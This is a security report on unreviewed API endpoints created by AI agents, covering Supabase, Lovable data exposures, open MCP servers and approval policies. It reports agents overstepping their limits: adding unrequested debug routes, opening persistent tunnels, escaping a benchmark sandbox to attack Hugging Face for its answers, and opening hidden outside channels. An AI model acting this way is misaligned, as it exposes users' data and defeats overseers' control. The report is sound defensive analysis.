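# Dynamically generated APIs: securing endpoints that AI systems create without human review

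## What it means for an AI system to create an endpoint

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one program offers to others. The APIs in this report work over a network. A program sends a request to an address, called an endpoint, to get data from another program or change data it holds. Usually a person decides that each endpoint should exist and writes the code behind it. AI coding assistants, app builders that turn a description into a running website, and AI agents now do some of that work alone. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands, editing code or deploying services. An endpoint that one of these systems creates is unreviewed if others can call it before any person has designed or approved it.

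Supabase, a large platform that hosts databases for web and mobile apps, said in a June funding announcement that AI agents now create most of the databases on its service (Supabase, 2026). In December, *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) put the agents' share of new databases at 60%. A Supabase database normally comes with a web API, so these figures give some idea of how many endpoints AI agents create, though they don't show how many of the databases a person checked.

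### A support tool that looks up accounts

Suppose an engineer builds a web page where a company's support staff can look up customer accounts. When a staff member types 17 into the search box, the page sends the request GET /accounts/17 to the company's account service, which returns the customer's name, email address, subscription plan and any note the fraud team has left on the account. GET /accounts/17 is an endpoint, which is one address together with one operation. GET is the standard web operation for reading something, while PATCH /accounts/17 would change the account and is a separate endpoint at the same address. The account service's endpoints together make up its API.

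A specification is a machine-readable description of those endpoints and their inputs and outputs, commonly written in a format called OpenAPI. For the support tool, it would list the address, require the account number to be a whole number, and name the fields in the reply. According to Akamai's *In the Dark about Shadow APIs?*, the OpenAPI standard is meant to let an organisation specify, and so know about, every endpoint and parameter. However, a web server will answer requests that the specification does not mention unless somebody has set up a check that compares requests with the specification.

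A gateway, a server that routes requests and applies access rules, usually sits between the outside world and the account service. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes three steps. The gateway matches each request to an endpoint, applies that endpoint's policy (such as a login check or a limit on requests per minute), and passes the request to a running copy of the service. A request that reaches the service without going through the gateway skips these steps.

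Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides what that caller may do and to which records. People often confuse the two, and most of the trouble with the support tool would come from identifying callers without checking what they may do. Chandramouli and Butcher call for five controls on every API call, including calls between a company's own systems: encrypt the connection, authenticate the calling program, authorize that program, authenticate the user behind it, and authorize that user for the particular record. For the support tool, the company has to confirm that the request comes from the support page, that the page may talk to the account service, that the user is a particular member of staff, and that this member of staff may read account 17.

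They also divide authorization faults into three kinds, which the same tool can illustrate. If authorization is missing, a customer who owns account 18 can log in, send GET /accounts/17 and read a stranger's record, because the endpoint checks that the caller is logged in but not that the requested record is theirs. This is an object-level authorization failure. If authorization is incorrect, the endpoint checks the wrong thing, such as whether the caller may view *some* account. If authorization is insufficient, a support worker opens an account they are allowed to view, but the response includes the fraud team's note, which support staff should not see.

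### A route written into an application

A web application has a list of routes, each linking an address to a piece of code. Once the application starts, it answers requests for every route on the list. Creating an endpoint can therefore take only three or four lines of code, and an agent with permission to edit the code can add one during almost any task.

*Phantom APIs Are Eating Your Attack Surface* (Ugochukwu, 2026) describes a case very close to the support tool. A developer asks an AI assistant for a quick way for support staff to see an account's status. The assistant writes a working route and, unasked, a second one for debugging, which accepts any account number and does not check the caller's permissions. A colleague reviews the change for logic errors and approves it, because nobody is in the habit of looking for endpoints that should not be there. The tests pass because they only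 check whether the lookup works. The specification stays the same because nothing in the build process forces an update.

According to Ugochukwu, the gateway then lets the extra route through because it has no rule for it. That depends on the gateway's configuration. Many gateways forward everything under a prefix such as /accounts/, so a new route under that prefix is reachable immediately. A gateway that forwards only listed addresses (a policy called default deny) would block it.

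The article is an opinion piece about unnamed companies, so it is better evidence of how this can happen than of how often it does. Controlled tests of coding agents give indirect support. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks and recorded actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting configuration. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it had permission to do, and in 17.1% when that statement was removed and the task was otherwise unchanged. These tests did not directly measure whether agents create extra routes, but a developer who types "let support staff look up an account" has also left out what the agent has permission to do.

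In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another benchmark, agents made unintended changes inside functions in up to 59.33% of coding cases, but they changed function signatures (the name and inputs by which other code calls a function) in almost every setting in fewer than 5%. The low rate of signature changes is reassuring about the risk that an agent will quietly alter an existing endpoint such as GET /accounts/17. It is much less reassuring about a debug route added alongside it, since a new route can leave every existing signature unchanged.

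### A table that becomes an API

The route in Ugochukwu's example at least appears in the code. On some platforms, an agent can create endpoints by creating a database table, without writing any route code.

Supabase, the best-documented case, runs databases on Postgres, a widely used open-source database system, and puts a layer called the Data API in front of each one. Supabase's *Data REST API* explains that a program called PostgREST generates this API from the database's structure, so any change to the structure shows up in the API immediately. In Supabase's (2025) example, once a table called customers exists, GET /customers fetches rows, POST /customers inserts them, PATCH changes them and DELETE removes them. Each table gets these four operations, so an agent that builds a small support application with ten tables creates forty without writing any routes.

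If the support tool's data sits in a table called accounts, the request for account 17 becomes GET /rest/v1/accounts?id=eq.17, where "eq" means "equals". The request passes through Supabase's gateway, which checks for a key. PostgREST then translates it into a single database query and runs it under a role, which is a named set of permissions. Callers who have not logged in get the anon role, and logged-in users get the authenticated role. A third role, service_role, is for the company's own server code.

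The key does little to keep strangers out because it sits in the web page's code, which every visitor's browser downloads. Supabase's *Securing your data* describes the key as safe to expose only when row-level security is on. The main protection is in the database and has two layers, which Supabase's *Securing your API* distinguishes. A grant is a permission that lets a role reach a table. Row-level security uses rules called policies to determine which rows the role may read or change. Postgres checks the grant before the policies.

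The table below shows what happens when a visitor who has not logged in and a logged-in customer who owns account 18 each ask for account 17.

| State of the accounts table | Visitor, not logged in | Owner of account 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No grant to either role | Permission error | Permission error |
| Grants to both, row-level security off | Reads account 17 | Reads account 17 |
| Grants to both, row-level security on, no policy | Gets no rows | Gets no rows |
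| Grants to both, policy: logged-in users see their own row | Gets no rows | Gets no rows, but can read account 18 |

The second row is the dangerous case, and for years it was easy to create by accident. Under Supabase's older default settings, which the company began to replace in 2026, every new table in the database's standard "public" area automatically received grants for all three roles. Row-level security came on automatically only for tables created through Supabase's Dashboard. Tables created with typed database commands or another tool, as agents commonly create them, needed a separate command to turn it on. Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public* warns that if that command never ran, anyone with the project's web address could read, add, change and delete rows.

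In the last row, support staff also log in with the role authenticated, so the policy hides account 17 from them and the tool does not work. An agent told to fix it might write a policy that admits every logged-in user, which makes the search box work but also opens every account to every customer. A correct policy has to distinguish staff from customers, and the agent can write it only if somebody has recorded who the staff are.

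Database functions also become endpoints, so a function named find_account can be called at /rpc/find_account. Row-level security does not apply to functions themselves. A function that runs with its owner's permissions can return rows that the caller could not have read from the table.

In an April notice about changing its defaults, Supabase (2026) explained that its original design dated from the service's launch, when a person reviewed each change to the database and turned on row-level security along the way. The automatic API stayed the same, but tables now also come from agents, scripts and AI platforms, and in many cases no person reads the diff, the line-by-line record of what changed.

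### A tool that an agent makes for itself

Some agents write tools for their own use and keep them. They usually make these tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to offer tools to AI agents. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. For example, an agent that handles support tickets might write a function to find an account by email address, save it as an MCP tool, and call it again for a later ticket.

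*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested this loop by giving agents two tasks in sequence. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and store a tool while doing it. The second was similar but potentially hostile. In the archive example, the new archive might contain a file path crafted to write outside the folder. The test was whether the agent would reuse its own tool without noticing that the situation had changed. The same thing can happen to the email lookup, which is harmless when a member of staff uses it but leaks data when a customer uses it through the chat window.

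A tool that an agent builds for itself is not always an endpoint. An MCP server can run as a private process on the same machine as the agent, where nobody else can call it, or it can listen at a network address, where other programs can. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of reusing such tools but did not measure how often they become reachable from outside. Exposing a private server to the network may take only a change of settings, and its code, written for a single trusted caller, stays the same.

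### A local service that an agent publishes

An engineer's half-built copy of the support tool usually runs on a laptop at an address that only that laptop can reach. It may have no login page, because the engineer is its only user, and it may hold a copy of real accounts. A tunnel makes this copy reachable from the internet. A small program on the laptop opens an outbound connection to a tunnel provider, the provider issues a public web address, and requests to that address travel back through the open connection to the local service. Firewalls mostly exist to stop incoming connections, so they may not stop this one, which starts from inside. The traffic also never passes through the company's gateway. Preview links, which many hosting platforms generate for each unfinished version of an app, also give drafts public addresses.

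The security company Elastic reconstructed a case from records on a Mac in July 2026. A Claude Code session, running with flags that reduced requests for human approval, started a Cloudflare tunnel to a service on the machine. It polled the login page of a tunnel address until the page responded, sent a username and password, and retrieved a summary of spending figures. It then turned the temporary link into a lasting service that could survive a restart. It installed LaunchAgents, which start programs automatically on a Mac, to keep the app and its tunnels running, and added a watchdog set to run every 60 seconds.

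Elastic declined to say whether this was an intrusion. The records fit a developer setting up remote access to their own dashboard, but they also fit something worse. Because they show only processes, files and network connections, it is unclear whether a person asked for the tunnel or the agent chose it as a convenient way to finish some other job.

### Three degrees of human absence

"No human review" covers situations that need different remedies. In the mildest case, a person prompted the AI and released the code without reading it, or read it while checking for other things, as the reviewer did in Ugochukwu's example. There is a diff in this case, so someone looking for the extra route could have caught it.

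In the second, the agent deploys the endpoint itself, by running the command that changes the live database or by opening the tunnel, as in Elastic's case. A log or a saved command may survive, but the endpoint was reachable before anyone could look at it.

In the third, the endpoint appears while a system is running, as a by-product of some task, and may be gone within hours without leaving a diff in any code repository. The agent that writes its own account lookup while handling a ticket belongs here if it serves the tool over a network. Database usage gives a hint of how briefly such endpoints may exist. The data company Databricks reported in 2026 that for about half of the agent-built applications on its platform, the database's computing power ran for less than ten seconds. But Databricks keeps storage separate from computing, so the data may remain after the processor stops.

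The degree to which human review is absent does not depend on how the endpoint came about. An agent can create the accounts table while a developer watches, during an unattended deployment, or as scratch space. Most of the published evidence concerns the first degree, where people shipped AI-written code they had not properly read. Evidence for the second comes largely from individual cases such as Elastic's. Evidence for the third consists of laboratory tests and platform statistics, with very little about endpoints that outsiders found.

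### How this differs from the shadow APIs people make

Organisations were losing track of their APIs long before AI could write code. Brown (2026), in *The Risks of Shadow APIs*, defines a shadow API as a reachable endpoint, in production or a similar environment, that is missing from the organisation's authoritative inventory and outside its normal controls, such as review, testing and monitoring. The inventory lists the organisation's APIs, their owners and where they run. In Brown's account, shadow APIs mostly come from ordinary pressures. A team keeps an old version of an endpoint running for a month because a partner still needs it, then forgets about it for a year. An engineer adds a route to export data during an outage and never removes it. Chandramouli and Butcher list similar cases, along with "zombie" APIs, which a newer system has replaced but nobody has switched off.

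Unreviewed endpoints and shadow APIs overlap, but neither group contains the other. Supabase's Data API generates its documentation automatically, so an accounts endpoint made by an agent can have a good description that no person has read. An endpoint that an engineer designed and discussed with colleagues but left out of the inventory is a shadow API, even though no AI was involved.

A third term, "phantom API", appears to be Ugochukwu's coinage and is little used outside Ugochukwu's own articles. *Phantom APIs* (Ugochukwu, 2025) used it for endpoints that exist in production although no one remembers designing them, and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Ugochukwu, 2026) used it for undocumented routes that an AI "hallucinated" into existence. By June 2026 the definition had widened to include hand-written routes that a hurried developer forgot, which makes a phantom API hard to distinguish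 from a shadow API. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses "phantom domain" for nearly the opposite problem, a nonexistent web address that a model invents and an attacker can then register to receive whatever people send there.

AI-made endpoints differ most clearly from the older kind in how fast they are created. Brown's engineers added their forgotten routes one at a time, usually for a reason they could have explained. An agent can create a database, its tables and their forty operations in a single session.

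The reason an endpoint exists is often missing too. A colleague who created /accounts/debug may be able to explain why, but an agent's session ends, and a later session asked the same question may produce a plausible explanation unrelated to what happened. People also leave companies and forget what they built, though, and an AI tool sometimes leaves a better record than they do. In one of Ugochukwu's anonymised stories, a healthcare startup found an endpoint exposing database connection details, and chat logs showed that it came from a junior developer asking ChatGPT for comprehensive health monitoring.

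That endpoint had been running for eleven months, so only some AI-made endpoints are short-lived. Most inventories rely on an API still existing when someone records it, which may not be true of the short-lived ones.

The faults in AI-created endpoints are familiar ones. If a customer can change an ID from 18 to 17 in a request and see a stranger's account, the endpoint needs a check that the account belongs to the customer, whether an engineer or an agent left it out. Brown's explanation of why automated release pipelines miss shadow APIs also applies here. A pipeline examines only the code that passes through it, so it misses routes opened by hand in a gateway's settings and tunnels from a laptop.

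## What has gone wrong with unreviewed endpoints

The best-measured failures come from apps whose database tables become endpoints automatically. Lovable, a Swedish service that builds web apps from plain-language descriptions, usually stores their data in Supabase, which creates endpoints this way. Many Lovable customers have no training in programming. They look at the app in a browser and publish it, often without reading the rules that control access to the database. These cases show the mildest lack of human oversight, in which a person requests the software and releases it without reading the code.

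### The Lovable scan

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer was examining Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns a LinkedIn profile into a personal web page. Palmer worked for Replit, a rival app builder. His *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* describes how he changed one of the page's database requests and received the whole users table, including the email addresses of about 500 people.

The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, checked whether other Lovable apps had the same fault. They got a list of apps from the platform's showcase, Lovable Launched, by querying an endpoint there that also lacked row-level security. A script then opened each app's homepage, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, and resent them with changes, requesting all rows where the page had requested particular ones. On the support tool, for example, it would change the request for account 17 to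 a request for every account. A database with sound rules would refuse the changed request or return only the rows that visitor may see.

Palmer counted 303 endpoints with inadequate rules across 170 of the 1,645 projects (10.3%). The open tables had names like users, transactions and subscriptions, and the data included names, phone numbers and payment details. Some endpoints gave out credentials. One was a database function called get_gemini_api_key, and two others, judging by their names, supplied access tokens for Google Maps and eBay. A stranger with a developer's key for Gemini, Google's AI model, can run up charges on the developer's account. Row-level security on the tables would not necessarily have closed these three endpoints, because they were functions.

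The key in Linkable's page was one that Supabase expects developers to publish, not a leaked secret key as Palmer first suspected. Palmer explains in *CVE-2025-48757* why it was enough to expose data. In a conventional web app, the browser talks to the company's server, which holds the database password and decides which records to send back. Lovable's apps left that server out, so the browser queried the database directly. Only grants and row-level security then limited what a visitor could access, and on the exposed tables the row-level rules were missing or too weak.

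The 10.3% could be wrong in either direction. The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it missed endpoints that apps use only on other pages or after login. Palmer also describes no step for separating leaks from tables meant for the public, such as price lists, so some of the 303 may have been harmless. Palmer's employer competes with Lovable. But other people found the same weakness. Albergotti's *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (2025) reports that another software engineer announced in April that he had "hacked" several sites on Lovable's recommendation page. According to Palmer, that engineer extracted personal debt amounts, home addresses and API keys. The US government's vulnerability database lists the flaw in *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (NVD, 2025), which notes that Lovable disputes the entry because it holds customers responsible for their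 own apps' data.

In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan to its product. By Palmer's account, the scan checked only whether a table had a policy, so a wrong policy passed. On 24 May Palmer went back to Linkable, by then a paid site that a Lovable employee maintained. Its policies now worked for logged-in users. But when Palmer removed the login header from a request, Supabase treated the caller as anonymous and still let it read and write to the table. Palmer inserted a record marked "paid" without paying.

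Taimur Khan, a security researcher, found a related mistake in an education app that Lovable had showcased. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* describes a check that turned logged-in users away and let everybody else in. Strangers could view more than 18,000 user records, delete accounts and change credit balances. Khan counted 16 vulnerabilities in the app, six of them critical. Both apps had access rules, but each let a stranger do more than a logged-in user. A developer who tests only while logged in, as most people would, could easily miss the fault on a site like Linkable.

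In November 2026 the German security firm Crissy Field reported a scan about a hundred times as large as Palmer's. According to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, the firm took 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and sent read-only requests using the key that each page gives its visitors. Of the 34,545 projects that ran on Supabase, 24,664 (71%) returned records to a caller who had not logged in.

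That figure and Palmer's 10.3% have different denominators. Palmer divided by all the projects in the showcase, however they stored their data, and on that basis Crissy Field's share is 15.5%. Many of the records were probably meant to be public, like a restaurant's menu, so the 7,403 sites where strangers could read email addresses are a better guide to the scale of the problem. They make up 21% of the projects on Supabase and a little under 5% of all the projects.

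The worst cases are harder to dispute. One service provider's database returned more than 1,000 passport records with nationalities and expiry dates, and a lifestyle forum's returned over 200,000 chat messages. The scan cannot show whether Supabase's new defaults have helped, because the web archive it used mixes old apps with recent ones.

### Apps that anyone could open

Palmer's scan found faults in the databases behind apps that looked normal. In May 2026, the Israeli security firm Red Access reported a simpler failure, in which people had published internal company apps with no login. The firm was looking for "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without permission. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reports that Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. On some of these services, a new app was public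 unless its owner changed a setting. Google and other search engines had indexed many of the apps, so an outsider could come across one by accident.

Accounts differ on how many of the assets held sensitive data. Axios reports that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) and TechTarget both report that roughly 5,000 looked corporate and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. The lower figure, about 0.5% of the assets, seems safer to use.

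Most of the other 99.5% may be what their owners intended. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, told Axios that it is "expected behavior" for a public app to be reachable from the internet. Base44 said owners had deliberately made two of the apps public. Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had not given them the web addresses they needed to check the findings.

Axios independently verified several of the exposures, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, a health company's record of ongoing clinical trials in the UK, and unredacted customer service conversations from a cabinet supplier. Red Access's list included conversations with patients at a children's long-term care facility and one couple's plans for a holiday in Belgium. Some of the apps went offline after the companies heard about them.

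Suppose an employee at the company with the support tool had used one of these services to build their own copy of the account lookup and left the visibility setting unchanged. An outsider could open the page and type 17 into the search box, without needing to alter any requests. The employee asked for the app and published it, but the engineers and security staff who would normally review it may not know it exists.

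### Tools that agents reuse in riskier settings

The figures for tools that agents write for themselves come from laboratory tests by Shao and colleagues, which correspond to the case with the least human involvement. They built 25 pairs of tasks, each based on a different known type of vulnerability, and ran eight models on them. In each pair, a harmless task came before a riskier one.

Their archive example shows how a harmless tool becomes dangerous. A tar file bundles files together and stores the path where each one belongs. The agent's tool may simply write each file to its stored path, which works well until an archive contains a file whose path is ../etc/passwd. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the tool could write outside the folder the user chose and, depending on where it starts, overwrite the machine's list of user accounts. Programmers call this path traversal. The tool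 can prevent it by working out where each file would land and refusing any that falls outside the folder, but the first task gives the agent little reason to include that check.

Shao and colleagues sorted the failures into those where the stored tool was vulnerable and those where the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for instance by skipping a check between steps.

| Model | Unsafe in the second task | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use |
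| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |

The average is 65.5%. The 76% in the paper's introduction is the figure for the worst model. With 25 cases per model, each case counts for four percentage points, and the best and worst models differ by only five cases, so it would be unwise to rank the models on these results.

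On average, flawed tools accounted for 34.5 points of the 65.5-point failure rate, and unsafe use of sound tools accounted for the other 31. A reviewer who caught every flaw when the agent saved each tool would therefore have prevented only about half of the failures, because the rest depended on how the agent later used the tools.

The team also tried more realistic cases by hand. In one, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used the tool on medical data, and it left in patients' ages and postcodes, which together can be enough to identify someone. The equivalent for the support tool would be a lookup that hides the right fields for one department and is then used for another.

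Agents can also bring in malicious code from other projects. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to wrap them as MCP tools. The highest refusal rate among six models was 7.28%. Prompting agents to assess a project's safety before wrapping it raised refusals to nearly 70% in the two models for which the paper reports figures.

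The 65.5% figure warrants some caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the runs and was also the safest of the models tested, though this may be a coincidence. The main results do not show how often the same agents would have failed the second task without a stored tool, so it is unclear how much of the danger comes from reuse and how much from the task. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the laboratories have replaced them several times since. Repeating the test with current models would be more useful than analyzing these numbers further.

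### MCP servers on the open internet

MCP servers that listen at a network address are easier to count than agents' private tools. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for them four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. Candidates came from eleven sources, including public logs of website certificates, code-sharing sites, package registries, MCP directories and search engines that index internet-connected machines. Padilla's software sent each address the protocol's opening message and kept only those that replied with a valid protocol version and a list of capabilities. Most candidates were not live MCP servers. In the third search, for example, 3,948 candidates produced 464 confirmed servers. The four searches together confirmed 640, and 414 of these went through a full set of tests.

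Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way for a program to obtain a limited pass from a login service and present it with its requests. A server without OAuth may still ask for a fixed password or an API key, so these servers were not necessarily open to anyone. In the third search, Padilla also counted servers that let callers use tools with no credential, and found 106 among the 464 (23%). Some of the remaining servers were little better protected, because Padilla often found fixed tokens that were empty or predictable.

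The 91.8% is probably also too high as an estimate for MCP servers in general. Padilla excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error. Another 226 of the confirmed servers missed the full tests because they had gone offline or rejected every probe. Servers that reject unknown clients are more likely to be well secured. Even so, most of the confirmed servers lacked OAuth, because the share without it would be 59% even if all 226 had used it.

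More alarmingly, 687 tools across the confirmed servers offered to run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without requiring a credential. In principle, anyone who can call such a tool can do anything on that machine that the server's account can do. Fewer than 687 servers may be affected, since one server may offer a dozen of these tools. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and declared inputs, and for ethical reasons sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. Some may run inside a locked-down container where a stranger could do little damage.

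The tests also led to 68 vulnerability reports, each of which Padilla checked by hand. In one, a document-search tool put the caller's input directly into a database query, so a caller could rewrite the query. In another, a tool for fetching web pages would fetch any address. A long delay in its reply suggested that it could reach the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials, but Padilla did not retrieve any credentials.

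Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not answer three days later. Padilla lists ordinary explanations such as preview deployments, restarts and laptops going offline. Servers in the most severe category disappeared less often (9 of 41, or 22%) than the others (184 of 423, or 43%). Padilla suggests this may be because people depend on them for real work, which is plausible but untested.

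Padilla found 640 servers, while the internet-scanning company Censys estimated in May that there were over 21,000. An earlier study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), took candidates from two search engines for internet-connected machines and confirmed them with the same kind of opening message. Padilla reports that the study examined 7,973 servers and that most lacked OAuth, though it covered only authentication and did not test the tools.

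Neither study shows how many of the servers were written or deployed by an AI system, so we can't tell how involved people were in creating them. Padilla attributes the missing logins to individual developers trying out agent software and putting it online with a single command. The studies do show what a new MCP server is likely to look like if nobody intervenes. That is relevant to an agent that deploys one, because the agent starts from the same software and defaults.

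### The Modal endpoint

In July 2026 an AI agent found and used somebody else's open endpoint. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to write working attacks on known software flaws. The models escaped the test environment, and from 9 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find the benchmark's answers. On the way they used the open endpoint to run code on Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power.

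Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that a customer had published an application that compiled and ran code sent by anyone, at a public address with no login. The code ran inside that customer's own container. Modal itself was not hacked, and it says no other customer was affected. It adds that customers can open their containers to the public in this way, but that this is never the default. The agent did not need to break anything at this step because it used the endpoint as built, though the owner had not expected such a caller.

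Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 29 July, citing an unnamed source, that the endpoint belonged to infrastructure tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. Hugging Face corrected its own account the next day. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had deployed the software and labelled it CyberGym, and it exposed an endpoint that the original project does not provide. Ugochukwu describes AI assistants adding extra endpoints to otherwise familiar software, but nobody has said publicly whether a person or an AI wrote this one, so the extent of human involvement is unknown.

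The case shows that an obscure endpoint can attract a caller who can do harm. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agent took about 17,600 actions during the attack and that most of them failed. A human intruder would be unlikely to make so many failed attempts. People who leave a test endpoint open for a week often assume that nobody will look for it, and this assumption gets weaker as it becomes easier to try thousands of possibilities.

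Two other cases come closer to AI systems opening their own channels while they run, without anyone planning it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI agents turned a service for storing software packages into an improvised message board. Researchers at Alibaba reported that their ROME model opened a connection to an outside machine during training.

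### Four recurring faults

Missing authentication is the most common fault in these cases, and it usually results from a default. Padilla traces the MCP problem to the protocol's original focus on servers running on the same machine as the agent, where the operating system keeps other people out. Its designers specified network access later and left OAuth optional, and the standard starter command produces a server with no login. Hosting platforms then give that server a public address. Some of the app builders in Red Access's report also made apps public unless the owner objected. In both cases, a person or agent who does nothing unusual ends up with an open endpoint, whereas the Modal customer's endpoint was open because of a choice the customer made.

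Object-level authorization failures, where a logged-in customer can read another customer's record, are nearly absent from the numbers, mainly because of how the studies tested. To find one, a tester needs to log in to one account and request a record that belongs to another. Neither Palmer's script nor Crissy Field's logged in, so an app with a policy that admits every logged-in user would have passed both scans. The apps in the Linkable and Khan cases failed to tie records to their owners, but there the caller did not even need an account. Many apps probably keep strangers out but let customers read each other's data, and none of these studies could have counted them.

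The other faults do more damage when an endpoint has more privilege than it needs. If the support tool's endpoint can only read plan names, a stranger who reaches it learns only plan names. Linkable's anonymous role could write as well as read, so a stranger could create a paid order. In Khan's example, a stranger could delete accounts and send bulk email. The shell tools in Padilla's study are the extreme case, because they accept any command when a developer may need only one.

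Exposed secrets let a fault in one system spread to another, so they are useful even to someone who has no interest in the server that leaked them. Anyone who finds a Gemini key in an open database can use a service that the database's own rules do not govern, and closing the table afterwards does not cancel the key. Padilla found that 18 of the 414 tested servers leaked tokens or similar credentials, for example in error messages.

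### No comparison with human-written endpoints

None of this evidence shows whether AI-made endpoints fail more often than comparable human-written ones. The finding that 10.3% of showcased Lovable apps had inadequate rules would suggest that AI does worse than human beginners if 2% of beginners' similar apps had them, but better if 20% did. A fair comparison would run the same scan on AI-built and human-built apps of similar age and purpose that use the same database service. Palmer and Crissy Field scanned only Lovable apps, Red Access looked only at the AI-building platforms, and the MCP studies did not record who wrote the code.

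The gap could be small. Padilla points out that Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data systems written by people well before AI coding tools, both shipped with network access and no authentication by default, and that fixing the installed copies was a large job. A human beginner who followed a tutorial to connect a web page directly to Supabase under the old defaults could have made the same mistake as Lovable's AI. However, Lovable's customers often could not have built a database-backed app without the AI, and a person who has to learn to create a table may also learn to protect it.

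Even if AI-built apps are left open at the same rate as apps people write, building more apps leaves more of them open. Suppose a company's staff used to write 20 small apps a year and left one in ten open, so the security team had two to find. If AI tools raise the number to 200 and the rate does not change, a team of the same size has 20 to find, and many of the new apps come from departments that never used to write software.

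The scans also count exposed endpoints, not intrusions. Palmer showed that a stranger could read data from 170 projects, and one engineer demonstrated it publicly, but there is little information on how many of those projects had data stolen. Server logs might show this, where the owners kept them. Of the open endpoints described here, the one on Modal has the clearest record of use by an intruder, and that record exists mainly because the intruder went on to attack a company that investigated and published its findings.

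## Deciding what an AI system may publish and who approves it

Most of the open endpoints in the Lovable, Red Access and MCP cases were open because a person or an agent accepted a default. An organisation can set its own default by deciding in advance what its agents may publish and who must approve it. Publishing here means making an endpoint reachable by anyone other than the agent and the person it works for, so a tunnel or a database grant counts as publishing, just as a formal release does.

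### Four policies

The strictest policy forbids agents to publish anything. An agent may write the code for GET /accounts/17, but a person releases it. This policy makes most sense where one leak would be very harmful and new endpoints are rare, as in a hospital records system that gains a few a year. It is also easy to enforce, because an agent with no deployment credentials and no way to open outside connections can't publish by accident.

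Staff can get around a ban on the company's own systems, though, by building something like an account lookup on an outside service. Knight reports that Kris Talajic, Supabase's head of sales for the Americas, said security chiefs want to keep innovation going without limiting the tools their staff can use. Harold Giménez, its vice president of product and technology, argued for getting everyone onto one standard system. Both have a product to sell, but the internal company apps that Red Access found on public addresses support their point.

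Another policy is to have a person approve every endpoint. The best argument for it is that recognizing some faults takes knowledge that no rule contains. Nothing in the accounts table shows whether support staff should see the fraud team's note, but a reviewer can ask the fraud team. Review takes time, though, which becomes a problem as soon as agents produce endpoints faster than people can read them.

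A company can also restrict agents to publishing from pre-approved templates. A person reviews a pattern once, such as "staff log in, look up one record by number, and see only the listed fields", and agents fill in the details. If the review takes four hours and agents use the template 200 times, that averages just over a minute of review per endpoint. But a fault in the template will be in all 200 copies, and the approval offers little protection if the agent can edit the part that checks the login. Supabase offers a less strict version, a set of written instructions for coding agents that includes the access-granting step. An agent can depart from written instructions, but it has much less room to do so if a program generates the table and its access rules from a few inputs.

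The last policy lets agents create any endpoint but keeps it unreachable until someone grants access. The strongest argument for it is that agents, as Giménez told Knight's colleagues, start quick, disposable workloads and may abandon them. If an agent creates 40 endpoints and abandons 35, nobody needs to review those 35, because they were never reachable. If someone forgets a step, the result is an error message instead of a leak. However, the policy's protection depends on how well the organization controls who can grant access.

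### Who may open an endpoint

These policies work well together because every endpoint can start closed, with the other three policies as ways to open it. The table below is a suggested starting point based on which data the endpoint touches, who can call it, and whether it can change anything. "Automatic rule" means that software opens the endpoint if it meets written conditions, such as requiring a login and having an end date.

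| Data the endpoint touches | Audience | Read only | Can change data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented or already public | Local machine | Automatic rule | Automatic rule |
| Invented or already public | Internal | Automatic rule | Automatic rule |
| Invented or already public | Internet | Template | Person approves |
| Ordinary business data | Local machine | Automatic rule | Template |
| Ordinary business data | Internal | Template | Person approves |
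| Ordinary business data | Internet | Person approves | Person approves |
| Personal or financial data, or credentials | Local machine | Template | Person approves |
| Personal or financial data, or credentials | Internal | Person approves | Person approves |
| Personal or financial data, or credentials | Internet | Person approves | Agents may not publish |

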